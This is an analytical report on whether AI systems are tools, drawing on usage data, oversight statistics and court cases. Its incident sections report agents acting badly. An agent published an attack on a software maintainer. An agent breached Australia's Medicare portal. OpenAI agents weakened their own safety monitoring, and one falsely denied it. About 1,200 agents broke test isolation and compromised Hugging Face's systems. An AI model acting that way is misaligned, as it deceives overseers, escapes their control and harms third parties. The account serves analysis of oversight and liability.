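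The words people use for AI may influence how they want to treat it, though public opinion can't determine whether it is a tool. Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. They also cite older experiments in which people who thought of crime as a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who thought of it as a beast. If "tool" and "friend" have similar effects, they could change which rules for AI the public will accept.

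## Usage records, incidents and a dispute over control

The word a person uses for AI is weak evidence of how much work they hand over to it. Anthropic can observe this more directly because it runs the Claude models its customers use. Its published figures suggest that people still make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. That division is compatible with the tool view as long as Claude's steps serve what the user wanted. Incidents in which they don't are a harder test of that view, as is a legal dispute in which the US government objected to the influence that a model's maker keeps over it.

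### Dishwashers and chainsaws

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), by the economist Autor and the Google executive Manyika, divides tools into two groups. Automation tools, such as dishwashers, cash machines and automatic transmissions, do a whole job without supervision. Collaboration tools, such as chainsaws, word processors and stethoscopes, are of little use without someone who knows how to use them. This resembles Brey's distinction between a car, which replaces the legs, and a telescope, which works with the eye. Autor and Manyika also warn that imperfect automation is not a step towards perfect automation, comparing it to "jumping halfway across a canyon" in a line quoted by The New Publishing Standard.

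Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude along similar lines. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) defines a conversation as automated when the user has Claude complete a task with little or no further input. The user might write only "translate this document", or might send an email back and ask Claude to make it more casual. In an augmented conversation, the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback.

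According to Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025, the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%, and automated use of the Claude.ai website had overtaken augmented use, by about 49% to 47%. Augmented use was ahead again in Anthropic's data from November 2025, by 52% to 45%, and its share was 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

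Businesses that connect Claude to their own software rely much more on automation, and Anthropic called it dominant among them in the November data. PPC Land reports that automation had fallen sharply by February but attributes the fall to a change in classification, so businesses may not have changed how they work.

The labels are imprecise. If a user asks the AI to revise a letter five times, Anthropic counts the conversation as automated, even though the user is judging every draft, much as a person using a chainsaw watches every cut.

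Conversations also make up a smaller share of Claude's use than they did, as long sessions with agents have become more common. The June 2026 report compares Anthropic's chat products with Claude Code, its programming agent. People who want a blog post typically go back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat products, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt, although the requests are similar. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points.

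So the same model can work like a chainsaw in one product and like a dishwasher in another. Autor and Manyika's distinction applies better to ways of working with AI than to AI systems. The split on Claude.ai can also stay steady while overall use shifts heavily towards delegation, if people who want to delegate use a different product. That would fit Gwern's prediction that competition would turn tools into agents.

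Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes a passage that gives a reason to expect the opposite. According to the passage, AI can help a worker with a high-stakes decision by taking in a farm's drone images and soil readings, or months of one patient's vital signs. But it is less trustworthy when it works alone because it doesn't follow fixed rules, so in most cases it will do better as a collaborator. This is plausible for farming and medicine but less so for programming, where agents have spread fastest and automatic tests can catch many of their mistakes.

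### What happens between prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude works in Claude Code after a user's request before stopping. The median is about 45 seconds. The much-quoted increase is in the longest 0.1% of these turns, which grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that they shortened because many new users joined or because people returned to ordinary work after the holidays.

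The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. It cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours. But METR measures how long a task would take a person, and a fast model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. The gap between five hours and 45 minutes is therefore weak evidence that users are holding the models back, and Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable.

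Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If every turn were equally likely to be interrupted, then in a typical session of about four turns, a new user would interrupt roughly one session in five and an experienced user nearly one in three.

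Anthropic takes this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in. That is probably true of many users, but the records don't show whether someone who doesn't interrupt is watching closely or not watching at all. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In about a third of these stops, it offers a choice between approaches. People most often interrupt to correct Claude or to give it information it lacked. Stopping to ask makes the agent safer, but it also means that the user, unlike a carpenter using a drill, often depends on the agent to recognise when it should ask for direction.

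A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted decisions instead of minutes. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and listed the meaningful decisions in each. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

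These numbers support much of the tool view, since users mostly set the goals. But Claude made nearly a third of the planning decisions, and in some sessions it made over 80% of them. In those sessions each prompt led to about 16 actions, twice as many as when the user kept control of execution. Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. The decisions that worry Cheong and colleagues, such as how long a program keeps people's data, can easily be among the 80% of execution decisions that Claude makes.

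Skill still matters a great deal, as it does with a chainsaw. One prompt from a user whom the model rated as an expert on the task led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success, with firm evidence such as a passed test, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Expertise here meant knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who has never written a program but knows exactly which rules the accounts must follow would count as an expert.

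Skilled users therefore get more out of Claude Code, as they would with a collaboration tool, even though it works on its own between prompts like an automation tool. The size of their advantage is uncertain, because a model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. Someone who writes precise instructions and confirms when the work is right may score well on both.

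In the June 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people who delegated more reported learning as much as everyone else. McLuhan would have expected some "self-amputation", and the survey can't rule it out, since people may not notice a skill fading while they still get the results they want.

In a sample of nearly a million actions Claude took for businesses that connect it to their own software, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, the opposite of what is needed if the aim is to supervise the work that is hardest to check. Anthropic sees these actions one at a time, without the rest of the customer's system, so it cannot tell whether a cryptocurrency trade really happened or whether someone reviewed the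 result afterwards.

### What "led" means at Anthropic

Anthropic's own research has moved further towards delegation than its customers' work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

The word "led" comes from a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the levels that matter most:

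- **Level 0:** AI has no part in the work.
- **Level 3:** AI collaborates, and can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **Level 4:** AI leads, which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **Level 5:** AI finds the problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involvement.

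More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of it was at level 5. Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and calls the list a first attempt that may have got some tasks wrong or left some out. Any percentage of "work" depends on how one divides the work and weights each part, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

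In everyday speech, someone who leads research chooses the questions, but under the definition used for this figure, a person still gives the prompt. Claude's role is closer to that of a contractor who takes a brief and returns a nearly finished job. The figure is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models could do the engineering for a new training method but could not invent a good one.

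The phrase "a person supervises" also needs some interpretation. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Another program reviews the records afterwards and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

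No staff could read a billion decisions, so automated checks are a sensible answer to Wiener's worry that machines act faster than people can criticise them. But software then supervises the individual steps, and the person at level 4 mostly sees the result. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions got through.

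Outsiders have checked some of this. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but thought they were the right choice.

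Readers can therefore rely on METR's judgement but cannot repeat it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle everything. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a reason to present Claude as very capable.

All these figures come from one company, and most concern software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the actions that Claude takes for businesses. The study of planning decisions also left out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of the total. The records are therefore good evidence of how programmers work with Claude while they are at the keyboard, but much weaker evidence about agents left to run unattended.

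### A rejected contribution and a published attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a small change from an account called crabby-rathbun. The programmer Willison (2026) writes that the code was clearly AI-generated and offered a minor speed improvement. The agent behind the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent appeared to be running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people operate an AI agent on their own machine.

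The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared.

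If that account is true, the operator asked for useful code, and the agent produced it, or something close to it, and then attacked a stranger. Saying that the operator attacked Shambaugh with a tool would misstate the operator's purpose. The comparison with an ordinary tool also fails here, because a hammer does not go on to do something its user never intended.

The operator may have had a vaguer goal, though, such as seeing what the agent would do, which almost any behaviour would satisfy. Participants in Köbis's experiments were similarly vague when they turned a dial towards profit and left the details to the machine. Few people would have predicted the attack, but once the post was public, the operator could have read it and shut the agent down. The operator had less of an excuse with each day that passed, like a dog owner who leaves the gate open for six days after a bite.

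Calling the agent a defective machine fits in that no sensible buyer would want software that does this, but it is less helpful as an explanation. A defect in a car is usually a part that fails or a design that falls short of its specification. Here every component may have worked as intended. The models wrote fluent prose, and the software published it under an account that the operator had provided. The fault lay in using these abilities against a person for declining some code. The operator had also combined parts from several makers, as in a home-built car, so it is hard to name a manufacturer whose product was defective.

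In a simpler case, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article containing quotations Shambaugh had never said or written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the writers had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotes, and that it had made them up because his blog blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

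"The users did it with a tool" describes that case well. The writers wanted an article and got one, and a short email to Shambaugh would have exposed the mistake. "Defective machine" also fits, because a program that can't open a page should report that it can't. Both episodes involved models that write text, perhaps similar ones. The main difference was that one had a person between the model and the public, who failed to check the output, and the other had no one in that position.

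### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's incident reports

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

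Whether someone used the agent as a tool for the breach depends on the instruction they gave it. If they told it to break in, the agent was a tool, and the breach was an ordinary crime committed with unusual equipment. If they gave it a legitimate job and it entered the portal along the way, they chose the goal but not the means. Similarly, a homeowner who wants only building work may hire a builder and later find that he took a short cut through the neighbour's locked garden. It would be odd to say that the homeowner used the builder to break into the garden, even if the homeowner ought to pay for the gate.

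The defective-machine account is stronger here than in Shambaugh's case because the agent has a manufacturer, OpenAI, and a product that enters other people's systems without permission is unsafe whatever went on inside it. The account is also easier to apply, since nobody needs to decide whether the agent had an aim. But a faulty brake does not select a target or take a series of steps to reach it, so engineers looking for the cause would have to examine what the agent was trying to achieve as well as which component failed.

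The three months before the government found out may matter more to the people affected than either label. When a driver hits a fence, the owner can see the damage, but an AI agent may leave few traces that its victims would notice, so they may have to depend on whoever holds its logs to tell them.

Other cases are harder to describe as defects. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

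Unlike a car that pulls to the left, an agent that weakens a safeguard that blocks its task has found a new means to its goal. That looks more like pursuing an aim than malfunctioning, even if the goal came from its user. The denial is harder to interpret, because it looks like a cover-up but a model can also make a false statement about its own actions for the same reason that it invents quotations, without meaning to conceal anything.

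OpenAI promised in September 2026 to publish such reports regularly and started with six, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. By mid-October it had published 19, most of them about events in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The reports show that agents sometimes do harmful things nobody requested, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the reports don't include the number of tasks that went well. A company that publishes no reports will look safer than OpenAI, perhaps undeservedly. Incidents involving agents on private machines may never become public unless the victim writes about them, as Shambaugh did.

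### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike the incidents, in which an agent did more than people wanted, the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense began because the department wanted to be able to do more with Claude than Anthropic would allow. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the government's systems.

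In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

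The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the designations rest on different laws. A government can have a real security concern and still be punishing a company for what it has said. But the rulings are hard to reconcile in spirit, because both designations came from the same dispute.

Both sides in the case treat Claude as something that people direct, and they disagree about which people. Neither side needs to suppose that Claude has a will. This supports the general view that AI is a tool, but it weakens the everyday argument that a machine simply does what its buyer wants. That argument fits a lorry better, because its buyer can choose the cargo without asking the manufacturer.

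A model's maker can still influence it after a customer has started to rely on it. The maker can write limits into the contract, as Anthropic tried to do, or change or withdraw the model. It has also shaped the model's behaviour in training, so its judgements about what is harmful stay in the model even on a computer that the maker can't reach. A military customer might worry about this because Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse entries when a harmful cause stood to gain, and slightly poorer work, unlike a refusal, may go unnoticed.

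### Products that their makers can still change

Car hire companies may forbid racing or driving abroad, and most software licences also restrict use. Makers can also change ordinary products remotely. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers after a dispute over the rights. In 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, Tesla temporarily gave some owners extra range by unlocking software-limited battery capacity. Neither an e-reader nor an electric car has general reasoning. The maker's continuing influence comes from the network connection, which a modern car can have as easily as a chatbot can.

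So a defender of the analogy can fairly reply that the Pentagon case shows how much cars have changed, and that buyers of any connected product get less control than buyers did in 1970. Governments also face this with weapons. Countries that fly the American F-35 fighter depend on the United States for software updates, and some of their politicians have publicly worried about it.

A general reasoning system still makes the problem worse. A car owner can test updated brakes on an empty road, but retraining a model may change its behaviour on any of thousands of kinds of task, and the customer can test only a few. The customer therefore has to trust the developer's intentions as well as its competence. Running a fixed copy of the model on the customer's own machines would prevent unwelcome updates, but the copy would keep whatever behaviour it had already learned in training.

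It would also remove a safeguard. Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems can stop an agent or report on it only while the company can see what the agent is doing. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had deliberately divided its work among several companies, and none of them could notice the pattern. Much the same influence that the Pentagon regards as a danger might have prevented that attack.

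The government's position is reasonable up to a point, since no army wants a supplier that can alter or withhold a system during an operation. But any company that hosts its own model can do that, so this ability alone can't explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Anthropic differed because it had announced which uses it would object to. If the risk consists of the power to interfere and a stated reason for wanting to, the company's speech is part of the evidence against it. That may be why one court saw a security measure and another saw retaliation. Treating speech as evidence of risk also gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their limits, which leaves buyers worse off because they don't know those limits.

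## What courts and statutes say about ownership and responsibility

The Pentagon case is unusual. Most decisions about whether AI is a tool concern ordinary things, such as a plane ticket, a job application or an online purchase. Judges in these cases have to decide which person or company bears a loss or holds a right, and they seldom have to settle what the software is. The answer varies by area of law.

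### Companies that blame the software

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

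In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including fees and interest, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected that idea and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

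The airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work. The case therefore only weakly supports the tool view. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) points out that apparently nobody gave evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably a much simpler program than today's. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

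A California statute has since ruled out a broader version of the excuse. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it narrow. The statute's definition of AI allows for systems with different levels of autonomy, so the legislature barred this defence without denying that AI can act autonomously.

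Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame somebody else. Suppose a company tells its agent to tidy a customer database, and the agent deletes a supplier's records. The company can't plead that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody would have expected the deletion. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer this well in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. A company that knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions can't easily claim to be surprised when its own agent does. On this argument, each published incident makes it harder for later defendants to claim that they could not have foreseen the harm.

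A much larger case began on 16 November 2026, when California sued the OpenAI Foundation. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and made misleading statements about safety. One incident behind the suit occurred in July. *The Law of Stop* recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

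Nobody at OpenAI chose those steps, but people chose to build the agents and to run the test with reduced safeguards. The state's allegations concern these choices, so the state can try to prove them without showing that the agents had aims of their own.

### A hiring program and a spreadsheet

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. By his account, he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which helps employers process applications, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. According to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*, Workday replied that it sold only a "configurable software tool" and compared itself to a firm that provides training in Excel.

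American discrimination law applies to employers and also to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday, the company rather than its software, was such an agent. Workday's customers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, which employers traditionally do themselves.

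Lin contrasted Workday's product with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, then emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is the employer's agent, because their products play no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly did play a part, and was "not simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria. This resembles the earlier distinction between a user who writes the formulas and a system that picks the steps.

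One of Lin's hypothetical cases exposes a weakness in the simple tool view. A vendor sells a program that it knows will reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor has merely supplied a tool, nobody seems to be liable for intentional discrimination, even though somebody plainly intended it. Lin thought the word "agent" in the statutes closes this gap.

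Critics such as Rehak worry that companies will call AI an agent to escape blame. In this case the company preferred the word "tool", and an argument about agency may make it liable. But Lin could reach that result only because a company was behind the software, so her reasoning would not help against a program with no identifiable vendor.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about unequal effects, which don't require proof of intent. Workday denies the allegations and told The Spokesman-Review that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control.

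In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for a collective action in the case, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025). In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that under this law Workday would answer for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. The following month Lin refused an early appeal, according to Mealey's (2026). Hoff's *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that in November Workday urged the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they can't show the tools affected them all in the same way. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

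### Defective software in Europe

Under product liability law, an injured person can get compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

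The directive deals with unpredictability and opacity, two of the features that make AI unlike a car. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. If a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove a defect, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can therefore be held liable even if nobody can explain why the system did what it did.

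A product also stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence makes much more sense for a kettle than for a model that the developer keeps changing. The developer's remote influence over the model, which worried the Pentagon, is therefore a reason to hold the developer liable.

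However, the directive covers only a limited range of harm. It compensates people for death, injury and medically certified psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, so Moffatt's fare, Mobley's rejections and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would fall outside the directive. It also wouldn't cover harm from open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

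Information isn't a product under the directive either. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the directive doesn't clearly settle whether the error is a defect in the software or mere information, like a misprint in an e-book. There is a good case for treating it as a defect, because the software composes the answer for one user and the developer can train the model to answer differently. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* predicts that European courts will face lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly contributed to depression or suicide.

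The directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so no court has yet used it in a case about AI.

### Software that acts for a customer

Contract law dealt with programs that act for people long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knows about it. The official commentary still describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and says that person is generally responsible for the results. It adds that future programs might act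 autonomously and not just automatically, and leaves courts to adapt the definition if they do.

The law can hold people to a purchase made through a tool even when it would excuse them from the same purchase made by a human agent. If an employee with authority to buy one box of paper orders 500, the employer can sometimes refuse to pay because the employee exceeded that authority and the seller should have known. A tool has no such authority to exceed, so if a shopping program makes the same mistake, its user will probably have to pay or persuade a court that the seller must have noticed the error.

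In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the contracts were void because the seller knew the buyers were mistaken about the price. Because the program had no knowledge of its own, most of the judges considered what its programmer had known when he wrote it. They found that he had not been taking advantage of a mistake, and held the exchange in breach of contract.

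This approach depended on the program being deterministic, meaning that it did only what its programmer had set it to do. It would be harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody wrote the rules the model follows, and its training may have ended months before anyone thought of the transaction.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over software that customers use but Amazon doesn't want on its site at all. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop and complained that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity's reply was close to a pure form of the extension argument. It said that the agent works for the user and so has the user's permissions, and that a shop that admits the user must therefore admit the agent.

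In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the same federal court as Lin, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a final decision and based partly on who is likely to win. She found that Comet probably entered the accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, so Amazon was likely to win under federal and California laws against computer intrusion. An appeals court put the injunction on hold later that month.

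The same appeals court had decided a similar case ten years earlier, in which Facebook's users let another company, Power Ventures, into their accounts. The judges compared it to a bank customer lending a friend the key to a safe deposit box. The bank can still throw the friend out for arriving with a shotgun. Amazon's argument depends on Perplexity being a separate company that keeps running the agent after the customer starts using it. The argument doesn't require Comet to be a new kind of thing, since Power Ventures' software couldn't reason much either.

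Perplexity also has a strong argument. A blind customer's screen reader, too, accesses Amazon's site with only the customer's permission, and few people would want a shop to be able to ban it. If courts let sites block software for any reason, customers will have less control over their own tools. A narrower rule might require agents to identify themselves and let sites exclude them only for specific reasons, such as security.

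### Telling a chatbot about a lawsuit

Two American rulings from February 2026 seem to disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot discloses it to another person. In *United States v. Heppner*, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges in New York, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He later gave these to his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the reports.

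Rakoff considered attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed and disclose it to others, including the authorities. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, but Rakoff held that it did not apply because Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

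In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, Sohyon Warner sued her former employer without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to help. The defendants asked for everything connected with her use of AI. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request and ruled that the material was protected as her work product. A person loses that protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands. Patti held that using ChatGPT did neither, since such programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

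The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Warner represented herself, so her preparations were work product in a way that Heppner's were not, according to Rakoff. The two protections also differ, since confiding in almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection survives most disclosures to people who are not opponents. Rakoff did not hold that Claude is a person, nor did Patti hold that everything people tell a chatbot is confidential. Other courts are free not to follow either decision, because both came from trial judges.

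Rakoff and Patti differ in how much attention they give to the company behind the chatbot. Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality rested on what Anthropic could do with the text, whereas Patti thought the administrators in the background made no difference. Rakoff's approach better reflects how the service works, but it may go too far. Email providers and online word processors also hold their users' text, and lawyers use them for confidential work every day. Rakoff answered the comparison with a word processor by saying that using one does not create a privilege either, which is true but doesn't explain why using one rarely destroys an existing privilege.

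He also suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, because it might then have functioned like a skilled professional who assists a lawyer. The same program could therefore count as an outsider or as part of the legal team, depending on whether the lawyers directed the client to use it.

### Output without an author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a program called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture of railway tracks under an arch of flowers. He applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a work's original author to be a human being.

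The court relied on the text of the Act. An author owns the copyright from the start, but a machine can't own anything. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and can pass to a widow or children. The court also observed that where the Act mentions machines, it describes them as tools, not authors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the decision stands.

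If the machine is a tool, one might expect its user to be the author. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, though a camera had produced the image, because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and light. Thaler eventually also argued that he was the author, because he had made and used the machine. The appeals court refused to consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office the opposite, so his case doesn't establish whether the user of an AI system can be an author.

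In a January 2025 report on AI and copyrightability, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. One of its examples was a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system filled in the cat's colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The user had supplied ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system had turned them into a particular picture.

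A user can still have copyright in their own contributions, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output, a creative arrangement of several images, or substantial later changes. The Office also accepted that authors don't lose any protection by using AI to assist with a work. Its report guides its own registration decisions, but courts don't have to agree with it.

The simple tool analogy does not predict this gap. Someone who writes a prompt is more like a patron who commissions a painting. The patron describes the picture, but the painter is the author, and the patron gets the copyright only if the painter transfers it. An AI system can't be an author, so there may be no copyright to transfer. Locke's argument gave the user a better claim to a machine's output than to the machine itself, but under the Copyright Office's approach, even the claim to the output can be weak.

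Legal rules differ on what a person must contribute to claim rights in something made with a computer. Under a 1988 UK law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who makes the arrangements necessary for its creation. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in an image he made with Stable Diffusion, citing his choice of prompts and settings. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office compared AI to laboratory equipment, so a person who conceives an invention with its help can still patent it.

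### The model, the copy, the account and the output

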